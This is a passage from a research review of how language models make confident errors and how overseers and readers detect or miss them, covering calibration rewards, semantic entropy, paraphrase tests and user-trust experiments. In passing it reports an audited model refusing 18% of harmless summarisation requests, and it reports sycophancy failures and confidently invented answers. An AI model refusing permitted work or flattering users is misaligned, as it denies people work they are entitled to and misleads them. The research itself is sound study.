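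The figure that rises with model size is a share of hallucinations, so it could rise because larger models make fewer errors from ignorance, even if the other kind of error becomes no more common. Also, a model that puts substantial probability on the right answer is, in one sense, less than certain of the wrong one. Some of these failures would look like confident errors to a reader even though the model's probabilities would show uncertainty.

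### Training models to state their doubts

If training makes calibration worse, different training might repair it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for a confidence *q* between 0 and 1 along with its answer. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared distance between *q* and that result. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

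$$p - \left[\,p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\,\right] = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, and stating 100% earns 0.20. The reward also favours accuracy, since *p*² grows with *p*. Without the points for a right answer, a model could earn a perfect score by writing nonsense and giving it 0% confidence.

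Damani and colleagues report that this training greatly improved calibration with no real loss of accuracy, including on kinds of question not in the training set. Ordinary training, which rewards only right answers, made calibration worse. Later methods apply the same idea to behaviour. The user sets a risk tolerance, and the model learns to decline to answer when the risk of error exceeds it, or to mark the individual claims it is unsure of.

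Calibration training needs questions with known answers, so it suits trivia and mathematics better than open-ended research. If people's judgements are used in place of known answers, the model learns to predict those judgements. Even when a model is well calibrated, a firm that discards every answer below 75% confidence loses seven right answers for every three wrong ones at the 70% level. Simhi and colleagues found many correct answers with low certainty, so a stricter cut-off that catches more errors also discards more correct answers.

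Such training can lower a model's confidence in errors it has no doubt about only if those errors have something in common that the model can detect. Suppose a model gives the same birthday for a minor composer every time it is asked, but is wrong about 70% of these composers. Repeating the question doesn't reveal the errors, but the reward depends on the truth, so the model can learn to give 30% confidence to dates of this sort. If the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, the best it can do is give them all the same confidence. That confidence may be perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show an overseer which answers to check.

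Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity can help reveal its confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read that activity, to distinguish right answers from errors on questions the model knew the answer to. A probe trained on one style of prompt worked nearly as well on the others, with a difference of less than 5%. Methods based on certainty did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones, and telling the model to reflect on its answer did worse still. Probes did better, and the best one, whose training examples included extra confident errors, beat existing methods by 1–5%. Many confident errors still went undetected, and probes need access to a model's internal activity, which the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do not give to ordinary users.

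## Does asking again or rephrasing expose a wrong answer?

Anyone who can query a model can ask it the same question several times and compare the answers. This needs no access to the model's internal activity and no answer key, so it works even on questions that the overseer can't answer. But it exposes only noisy errors, where the answer changes from one attempt to the next. Rewording the question can catch some of the errors that repetition misses, because a few wrong answers depend on a particular phrasing.

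### Measuring disagreement with semantic entropy

Comparing answers letter by letter doesn't get far, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as text but mean the same. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. They used ten, at a temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
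2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a second language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a distribution is spread.

If *p*ⱼ is the share of answers in group *j*, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j$$

The full version weights the answers by their token probabilities. A simpler version just counts the answers, so it works on any chatbot, and it performed about as well.

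Suppose all ten answers mean the same. There is one group with a share of 1, and because ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0. Now suppose that the answers fall into groups of 4, 3 and 3:

$$-(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09$$

The score is in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30 nats. An overseer can pick a cut-off and look up the answer to any question that scores above it.

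Farquhar and colleagues tried this on 30 combinations of models and question sets. The average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy computed over the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its own answer was true. The models came from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old. For longer texts, the researchers split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 factual claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and put those questions back to GPT-4. The method can group answers wrongly, as it did when some samples dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. It treated these as conflicting and flagged a correct answer.

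Farquhar and colleagues target "confabulations", wrong answers that are also arbitrary, so that something as irrelevant as the random seed can change them. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a common misconception from its training data, reasons badly in a systematic way, or was rewarded in training for falsehoods. They argue that confabulations are a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy outperformed a trained classifier that could in principle detect the other kinds too. That inference is weak, because the classifier was simple and trained on a few hundred examples per question set, and may have done worse for that reason alone.

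*Too Consistent to Detect* measured how much the exclusion matters. When every error in the test varied between samples, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. When every error was self-consistent, it fell to between 0.36 and 0.54. The drop is almost true by definition, since the samples always agree on a self-consistent error. Right answers sometimes vary, so the method can rate the errors as more reliable than the right answers, which puts the AUROC below 0.5.

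Self-consistent errors were harder to tell from right answers than varying errors were with every method tested, including those that don't compare samples. Average token probability separated right answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.86, but from self-consistent errors with an AUROC of only 0.46 to 0.63. For probes of the model's internal activity, trained and tested on the same question set, the AUROC dropped from between 0.86 and 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.86, which still gave a useful warning.

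### An audit of Apple's on-device model

If most confident errors were stable, asking again would do little to expose them. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) provides evidence on this from a language model with about 3 billion weights that Apple lets app developers run on users' own devices. An app can show the model's output directly, typically without server moderation or human review.

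The researchers asked the model to state its confidence in each answer and counted 80% or higher as confident. On trivia and general-knowledge questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8%. The AUROC of that confidence was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing at which answers were right, and the expected calibration error (ECE) was 70 points. About 68% of its answers were confident and wrong.

They also wrote 110 questions with false premises, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently invented an answer to 69% of them, compared with 7–26% for three other small models. But it also refused 18% of harmless requests to summarise a text, while the other models refused none.

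The visible features of a confident answer barely helped to predict whether it was right. Pandey and colleagues took 3,019 confident short answers, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features of each, including length, readability, hedging, specificity and stated confidence. A classifier that used all 15 to predict which answers were right had an AUROC of 0.55, with an uncertainty range of 0.53 to 0.57, just above chance. A more flexible classifier reached 0.57. Both scores fell short of 0.60, the minimum the researchers had set for a useful signal. They also say that the Apple model's errors were harder to detect than any other model's, but their figure for Google's Gemma, 0.54, is about the same.

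None of the 15 features captures what an answer claims, so a reader who knows the subject might still notice a mistake. The audit had no human readers, so it didn't measure how often that would happen.

Agreement between samples did much better. Over five samples it had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on mathematical word problems. The best cheap signal, the length of the response, reached 0.68 on the mathematics and was useless on the trivia. Pandey and colleagues then built a check that draws five samples and withholds the answer when they disagree too much. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

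| | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| **103 factual questions** | | |
| Right | 44 | 24 |
| Wrong | 59 | 5 |
| Withheld | 0 | 74 |
| **76 false-premise questions** | | |
| Confidently invented answer | 57 | 2 |
| Declined or withheld | 19 | 74 |

The share of false-premise questions for which the model confidently invented an answer fell from 75% to 3%, and its accuracy on the factual questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. The model had stated high confidence in all 59 of its original factual errors, but 54 of them varied enough across five samples to be caught, so this model's stated confidence had very little to do with how stable its answers were.

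The check also withheld 20 of the 44 right answers. Withholding the same number of answers, 74, at random would have been much worse, letting about 17 errors through and leaving accuracy at 43%. But a check that withholds 72% of answers to ordinary questions was bound to stop many invented answers too, so the false-premise result is a little less impressive than it looks. The check also raised the number of calls per right answer from about 2.3 (103 calls for 44 right answers) to about 21 (515 calls for 24).

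On a phone, those calls use battery and time. Pandey and colleagues suggest saving the check for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences, and note that a looser threshold would keep more answers but let through more errors. A stronger model should also agree with itself more often when it is right, so the check would discard fewer correct answers.

More samples catch more errors, but with sharply diminishing returns. If a wrong answer has a probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *k* independent attempts all repeat it is *p*ᵏ:

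| Probability of the wrong answer | Chance that five attempts all repeat it | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of a different answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8% | 6 |
| 90% | 59% | 29 |
| 99% | 95% | 299 |

In the last row, even a successful search would probably find only a few answers out of about 300 that differed from the rest, and those few would hardly persuade anyone that the majority was wrong.

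### Changing the words around a question

Repeating a question in the same words can't expose an error that depends on the wording. Suppose a model always answers one phrasing wrongly and two others correctly. Asking the first phrasing ten times gives the same wrong answer each time, with an entropy of 0. Asking it four times and each of the others three times gives four wrong answers and six right ones, with an entropy of 0.67 nats. Some of the confident errors that Simhi and colleagues collected depended on the wording, since the models gave the right answer when asked plainly. Farquhar and colleagues propose rephrasing as an extension of their method and compare it to cross-examination.

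In 2021, Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced ParaRel, a collection of factual queries that are each worded in several ways, and showed that the language models of the time often gave different answers when the wording changed. Much of the later work has varied the prompt's format or used multiple-choice questions.

*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, from May 2026, is one such audit. Its main robustness test covers ten instruction-trained models with 1 to 8 billion weights, on five benchmarks that range from judging the sentiment of a sentence to answering science questions. Each model answered the same 500 items per benchmark in five versions: a plain instruction, the instruction moved to the front, three worked examples added, no explicit instruction, and a request to reason step by step. The audit measured the gap between a model's best and worst accuracy over the first four versions.

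On the sentiment test, accuracy varied by 8 percentage points for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and by 50 for the larger Mistral-7B. Among these models, the larger ones were not reliably more robust. A 7-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 varied by 92 points, so its worst accuracy was at most 8% on a test with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. A result that far below chance suggests that the scoring program was misreading the model's output.

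The audit caught this fault in its fifth version. Asking five of the models to reason step by step seemed to cut their average accuracy on science questions from 80% to 14%. The scoring program was looking for the answer at the start of the output, where the models had written words like "Let" or "First". Accuracy was 76% when a program searched the same text for the final answer, and 81% when each model added a single letter at the end. An overseer has to check that the grader can find the answer before concluding that the wording changed the model's answer.

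These tests provide little evidence about stable errors. They changed the instructions around each question but not the question itself, and they compared overall accuracy without checking whether the same wrong answer came back.

### Rewording the question itself

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reworded test questions using GPT-4.1-mini. Automatic filters removed paraphrases that stayed too close to the original or changed its meaning. Human annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92–98% of them, depending on the test set. Thirteen models then answered each wording with randomness switched off, so any difference between a model's answers had to come from the wording.

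Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by less than 5 points, but some answers went from wrong to right and others from right to wrong. On SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right with the original wording. Giving each question its most common grade across the wordings produced 38.4%, but the two grades differed on 14% of the questions. GPT-4.1 was right on every wording of only 25% of the questions, and on at least one wording of 49%.

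For catching errors, the most useful figures concern the questions that a model did not get right at first. The table gives the share of these that it got right under at least one rewording:

| Model | SimpleQA (obscure facts) | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 45% | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9% | 43% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 40% | 50% |
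| Qwen-3 32B | 5% | 36% | 46% |
| Llama-3 8B | 4% | 33% | 64% |

The low figures for SimpleQA make sense, since no rewording can draw out a fact that the model never learned. The ones for TruthfulQA are more surprising. Misconceptions picked up from training data are a standard example of a consistent error, yet GPT-4.1 got nearly half of its failures right when somebody put the question differently. (There were only about a hundred of them, and some were refusals to answer.)

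The SimpleQA column does not show that 80% of GPT-4.1's errors are stable. About a fifth of the answers that were not right were abstentions, and a rewording can also expose an error by producing a different wrong answer. On the mathematics questions, Faghih and colleagues tracked the actual numerical answers. Llama-3 8B's most common grade covered 88% of wordings on average, but its most common numerical answer covered only 78%, so some of its apparently consistent failures were several different wrong answers.

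Rewording a question is an unreliable way to expose a wrong answer, because right answers often change too. On SimpleQA, at least one rewording changed the grade of 34% of GPT-4.1's right answers and 42% of its other responses, so treating every change of grade as a warning would flag right answers almost as often as the others. In practice, an overseer has no grades and compares the answers themselves. This should work better, because it also reveals a switch from one wrong answer to another.

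Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering, which they describe as a way to recover hidden knowledge. Six of seven models got more questions right. But GPT-3.5's right answers rose only from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%, because it abstained much less. For someone relying on the answers, the few extra right ones don't make up for so many more wrong ones. Paraphrases seem more useful when the overseer compares the model's separate answers to them than when the model reads all the paraphrases and gives one answer.

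### Consistently right or consistently wrong

A model can repeat the same wrong answer, so agreement alone doesn't show that an answer is right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tried to test the answer further by adding an irrelevant sentence on the same topic to the prompt. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. They took 30 samples without such sentences and 30 with them, and measured how far the distribution of answers shifted.

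They compared this signal with the others on six benchmarks. These are the AUROC values for three of them, averaged over 16 models:

| Signal | Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | Arithmetic word problems | High-school statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Agreement among repeats | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Agreement among paraphrases | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.55 |
| Stability under added sentences | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.60 |

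Stated confidence was close to useless, as in the Apple audit. Paraphrasing did slightly worse than plain repetition on all six benchmarks, possibly because the language model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning. The added sentences did best on all six, but by only two hundredths on the statistics questions, where every method was weak.

To see why, Wu and colleagues sorted the questions by accuracy and stability. Questions that models tend to get right are "mastered" if the answers stay the same and "brittle" if they change. Questions that models tend to get wrong are "biased" if the answers stay the same and "unlearned" if they change. The statistics questions included a large cluster of biased ones, which the researchers attribute to shared misconceptions, while most SimpleQA questions were unlearned. If this explanation is right, asking again should work well on obscure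 facts and poorly on statistics, which roughly matches the table.

Wu and colleagues drew the borders between groups at the median accuracy and median stability, so the size of each group depends partly on the other questions in the study and isn't a rate of stable error. Their score also compares the answers given with and without the extra sentence, but doesn't require the answers within either set to agree. A model that guesses evenly among four options in both cases would show little shift, so its questions could be placed in the "biased" group even though its errors are entirely random.

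### Errors that survive both tests

A fully stable error survives both repetition and rewording. The studies above mostly test one at a time, and their results can't simply be multiplied. Suppose 30% of a model's errors survive repetition and 40% survive rewording. If the two were independent, 12% would survive both. If every error that survived repetition also survived rewording, 30% would survive both. The true figure is probably closer to 30%, since a wrong answer that the model is very likely to give, such as "walk" to the car wash, should be harder to change by either method.

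No one appears to have published a measurement of how many wrong answers from the frontier models of late 2026 persist through both repeated asking and rephrasing. The closest evidence on fairly recent commercial models comes from *PersistBench* (2026), which tests for failures connected with a chatbot's long-term memory of its user. *PersistBench* reworded 50 samples and compared failure rates. In the test of whether memories leak into unrelated topics, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate went from 36% to 34% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 68% to 76%. In the sycophancy test, GPT-5.2's stayed at 52%.

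Equal rates can hide large changes in which samples a model gets wrong, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA. GPT-5.2 might have failed the same 26 samples both times or a partly different set. Only Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy result shows that the same failures persisted, because the model failed every sample both before and after the rewording. But that result comes from a single rewording of a test designed to provoke the failure, and a tendency to flatter may be more stable than a mistaken fact.

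Researchers could measure the missing figure with existing methods. They would ask each question in several wordings, repeat each wording several times, group all the answers by meaning, and count the questions on which one wrong meaning dominates throughout. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* already has a design like this. With 1,000 questions, ten wordings and ten repeats of each, the test would take 100,000 calls per model. A laboratory can run that test once per model, but an overseer can't make a hundred calls to check every answer.

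## Do people notice a confident error when they read it?

Someone who reads a single answer can't tell whether the model would give the same answer again, so they can judge it only by its wording, what they already know, and what they look up. In experiments, wording strongly affects whether people believe an answer but does little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Readers' judgement and the model's own

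Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty reaches the people who read its answers. They showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The comparison was the model's own probability for each answer, which the participants never saw. The table gives the AUROC of each signal:

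| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Readers of ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Readers of explanations worded to match the model's probability | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The 122 people who read ordinary explanations did only slightly better than chance, and not much better than the classifier Pandey and colleagues built from 15 surface features of the Apple model's answers.

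They also overrated the multiple-choice answers. Their calibration errors were 26 points for GPT-3.5 and 29 for PaLM 2, compared with 10 and 15 for the models' own probabilities. Some of this may come from the questions, which the researchers picked to cover the whole range of model confidence. As a result, the models were right only 50–63% of the time, whereas GPT-4o mini got 85% right on a broader sample of the same trivia. Anyone used to a chatbot that is usually right would look overconfident on these questions. But rating every answer too highly wouldn't by itself lower the AUROC.

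Participants then answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, with the model's answer visible. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

Readers catch errors more easily when they can check the answer directly. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, asked people, mostly non-experts, to mark model outputs as correct, incorrect or evasive. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science and reformatting information. People rarely accepted wrong answers to easy additions and to many of the anagrams, which anyone can check by rearranging the letters. Elsewhere, they accepted so many wrong answers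 that the researchers could not call any level of difficulty safe, and they often accepted them even on questions they could recognise as hard.

Zhou and colleagues also compared 32 models, up to GPT-4. Larger models with more training on instructions avoided fewer questions, and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones. Part of this change is less alarming than it sounds, because the study counted garbled output as avoidance. The trend has also partly reversed, since some leading models of late 2026, such as Gemini 4 Carbon, decline most of the obscure questions they can't answer correctly. The finding about human readers has probably held up better, because a wrong answer about geography is no easier to spot than it was in 2024.

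### Confident phrases and long explanations

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm completely sure it's" | 92% |

The participants had little to go on except the phrase, so these percentages probably exaggerate its effect. They also measure only how much people trusted each phrase, not whether people were better at rejecting wrong answers.

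Steyvers and colleagues measured this with their other 179 participants by varying both the confidence and the length of the explanations. The shortest version was a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]". The longest added a paragraph of reasoning, typically 60 to 115 words. Longer explanations gave people more confidence in both right and wrong answers but didn't make them better at telling the two apart. The AUROC was 0.54 with the long version and 0.57 with the bare statement.

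### An answer in hand discourages checking

In most real settings, people can look things up. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Most also saw a fictional AI search engine's answers, which the researchers had adapted from real Copilot responses. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

People without the AI reported searching the web on 93% of questions. Those who saw its answers without hedges reported doing so on only 19%, and they were less accurate (64% compared with 74%). When the AI was right, it raised accuracy from 78% to 89%, but when it was wrong, accuracy fell from 65% to 33%. By these figures, the AI would do more good than harm if it were wrong on fewer than about a quarter of the questions, as many current systems would be. But people accepted two-thirds of its wrong answers,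 though they were free to check them.

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out. In the second of two experiments in Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, 300 people were randomly assigned to plan events, such as a camping trip or a staff retreat, with or without advice from GPT-4. The researchers had deleted three important steps from the advice for each event. People with the advice included more of the steps in a model plan than people without it (56% compared with 44%), but fewer of the deleted steps (18% compared with 25%).

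Colombatto and colleagues conclude that advice raised people's confidence in the AI and in themselves. There is fairly good evidence that it raised confidence in the AI, which advised people rated about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after the task. The evidence about self-confidence is weak. The two groups' average ratings of themselves did not differ, and the conclusion depends on a barely significant difference in how closely people's ratings after the task followed their earlier ones. Any boost also disappeared by the next event, which everyone planned alone.

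### Does hedging help?

Kim and colleagues tested whether hedging makes people less likely to accept an AI's errors. They added hedges to half of the AI's answers, chosen at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. One group saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and another saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often than people who saw no hedges (75% of the time instead of 81%) and answered more questions correctly (73% instead of 64%). Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

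The uninformative hedges probably improved accuracy because they prompted people to check. The first-person group reported searching the web on 34% of the questions with a hedged answer and 23% of the others. A search tends to show whether an answer is right, even when the hedge gives no indication.

Lower agreement could also mean that people simply trusted everything less. An exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues helps to separate these explanations, because it reports accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers. Converted into rates of agreement, the results are:

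| | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges on any answer | 89% | 67% | 22 |
| First-person group, unhedged answers | 92% | 56% | 36 |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89% | 48% | 41 |
| Impersonal group, unhedged answers | 95% | 67% | 28 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83% | 52% | 31 |
| No AI (reached the same answer unaided) | 78% | 35% | 43 |

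A larger gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones means that readers are better at telling them apart. In the impersonal group, a hedge reduced agreement with wrong answers by 15 points and with right ones by 12, so most of its effect was a general fall in trust. The first-person hedge was more selective, reducing agreement with wrong answers by 8 points and with right ones by 3. But the first-person group was already more discerning than the group without hedges, even when reading unhedged answers. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful throughout, or these 92 people may have been more careful to begin with.

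The cost of hedging everything depends on how often the AI is wrong. Let *w* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *g* the gain in people's accuracy when a hedge accompanies a wrong answer, and *c* the loss when it accompanies a right one. Hedging every answer improves overall accuracy only if

$$w > \frac{c}{c+g}$$

Based on the differences within each group, this threshold is about 43% for the impersonal hedge and 26% for the first-person one. The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, so its error rate was above both. If a model were wrong only 5% of the time, impersonal hedges on all its answers would lower people's accuracy by about 10 points, and first-person hedges by about 2.

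These estimates are rough. If the comparison is with the group that saw no hedges, the threshold for the impersonal hedge falls to about 26%, and the first-person hedge does no measurable harm when the answer is right. However, people who saw the first-person hedge were less willing to use the system again. The experiment also didn't test a system that hedged every time, and readers would probably learn to ignore constant hedging.

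Hedges should help readers more when they appear mainly on wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which an explanation's wording matched the model's probability. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept the "not sure" version when the probability was 0.65 or lower, and the "sure" version when it was above 0.75. This raised readers' AUROC from about 0.6 to between 0.65 and 0.69. Readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones, rather than just trusting all answers less, although the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUROC for GPT-3.5 was 0.65, still above the 0.59 for ordinary explanations.

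Yet the participants' own answers were no more accurate. They could tell more often that the model was probably wrong, but they didn't know enough to find the right answer. This could still help someone who only has to decide whether to accept an output, because they could reject a doubtful one or send it to an expert.

Informative hedges might work best when people can also look things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested something close to this with 192 people and eight medical questions. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, and half were wrong. Participants could search the web and follow links. Three of the four groups saw estimates of the model's uncertainty rather than random hedges: a score for the whole answer, scores for each step of its reasoning, or shading on uncertain words.

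None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more, perhaps because a few red words made the rest of the answer seem trustworthy. The other two displays left people less confident in their own answers, and the scores for each step also led them to check outside sources less.

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard for accuracy to improve. The estimates may also have been poor, since the researchers didn't select them for quality and models are often overconfident when wrong. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study, found that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Hedges based on such confidence would be too rare on hard questions, where people need them most, and too common on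 easy ones.

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated either Steyvers's or Kim's experiment with the leading models of 2026.

### Experts with two AI teammates

Expert readers do much better, at least on subjects they know. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 experienced quiz players who competed in teams alongside 16 AI agents, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the questions analysed here, each team first answered alone, then saw answers from two agents with explanations and confidence scores, and then made a final choice. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time and their final answers 82% of the time. An agent picked at random was right 59% of the time.

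The teams replaced a right answer of their own with a wrong AI answer only 1.7% of the time. But when they had no answer, or had little confidence in theirs, they adopted an AI answer 96% of the time, although the AI was right in only 73% of these cases. Like the lay readers, they had trouble spotting errors when they couldn't draw on their own knowledge.

Confidence scores had little influence. One of the researchers watched recordings of the games and noted what teams relied on when they revised an answer: agreement between the AIs in 55% of cases, the team's own knowledge in 35%, an explanation in 4% and a confidence score in 2%. Teams that followed the scores were right only 52% of the time, though they did so on at most about 30 occasions. In one game, a team was asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered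 nitrogen with 87%. The team had already answered nitrogen, which was correct, and kept it.

Explanations could also mislead. Teams tended to choose those that contained quotations, but coherent reasoning was a better guide to whether the answer was right. These findings are observational, and the teams got to know the agents over several rounds, so some of their choices reflect the agents' reputations as well as what was on the screen.

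For someone who sees only one output from each system, agreement between two agents is the closest available test of stability. It protects well against slips that only one agent makes. But when both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned their own correct answer more than 10% of the time. Gor and colleagues also report that revisions based on AI agreement were always right, which is hard to reconcile with that figure unless they attributed the mistaken changes to something else.

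## Do people learn when to distrust a confident model?

Most people use the same chatbot many times, so they can learn things they couldn't learn from a single answer, such as which subjects it gets wrong or how far to discount its confidence. In experiments, people have learned both, sometimes within fifty questions, but nearly always because the experimenters told them right after each answer whether it was correct.

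### Advisers with good and bad records

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. Participants then discussed five of the questions with the same AI adviser, one per conversation, and could change their answers. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers counted how many people switched.

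The first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, differed in whether participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. The last question was one on which the participant felt unsure. The third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a much harder test. The last question was the one that the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), so the adviser was always wrong about it. The table shows how many people switched to the adviser's answer on the last question:

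| Adviser's record so far | Unsure, with feedback | Unsure, no feedback | Sure and right, with feedback | Sure and right, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 95% | 90% | 67% | 38% |
| Half right | 80% | 88% | not tested | not tested |
| Always wrong | 61% | 89% | 21% | 48% |

People relied less on an adviser with a bad record when they received feedback, but the record made no detectable difference when they didn't. The always-wrong adviser's lead of 48% to 38% in the last column is not statistically significant, so it doesn't show that people trust an adviser more for always being wrong.

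With feedback, 67% of people gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of because an adviser with a perfect record argued against it, compared with 38% without feedback. Feedback that confirms an adviser's good record seems to make its first error more dangerous.

Feedback also didn't fully stop people from following the always-wrong adviser. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed it after watching it fail four times in a row. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched answers anyway because they were unsure. But the same group rated the adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, so many people followed an adviser they said they distrusted. This may be partly because the adviser could argue for its answers. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a hint that named an answer. With feedback, 6% followed the always-wrong hint, compared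 with 21% who followed the always-wrong adviser in conversation.

People without feedback noticed some of the false advice. On the early questions in the second experiment, when adviser and participant disagreed, participants followed the always-right adviser 83% of the time and the always-wrong one 53%. Participants felt sure of themselves on these questions, which probably helped them resist. But they didn't become warier of the adviser, and 89% of them followed it when they reached a question they were unsure about.

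The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers and always gave participants feedback. When GPT-5 had a perfect record, 90% of people switched to its answer, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to tell apart. On the first question, before any adviser had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and falls only when people see evidence of error.

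These were five short conversations in one sitting, with no money at stake, and the model argued for falsehoods on instruction instead of making its own mistakes. The results could be different over months of ordinary use.

### Always wrong or wrong half the time

In these experiments, the half-right adviser comes closest to noisy error and the always-wrong adviser to stable error. The half-right adviser is no more useful than a coin flip. But on two-choice questions, an always-wrong adviser should be as useful as an always-right one to someone who gets feedback, because the other option is always correct. A perfect learner would therefore never have switched to the always-wrong adviser's answer. With feedback, participants followed it less than the half-right adviser (61% versus 80%), but the difference just missed statistical significance. Without feedback, the figures were 89% and 88%.

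The advisers also differed in accuracy, so this isn't a clean test of stability. By the last question the always-wrong adviser had made four errors and the half-right one had made two, and more errors reduce trust whatever their pattern. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw ten diagrams, of which one, three or five came out wrong. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents for each success. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. Whether the failures fell on simple or complex diagrams made no significant difference.

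Those bids changed surprisingly little. If people had expected the tool to keep succeeding 90%, 70% or 50% of the time, they should have bid about 45, 35 or 25 cents. But they had to write the instructions themselves, so they may have doubted their own skill as well as the tool.

The advisers also never faced the same question twice, so nobody could see whether their errors were stable. A fairer test would compare two advisers that are each wrong on, say, 30% of questions, one only on a recognisable type of question and the other at random. Few researchers have tried anything like this. Anthis and colleagues propose, as a next step, varying how easily people can learn the pattern of errors, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little work has compared different patterns.

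### Errors that follow a rule

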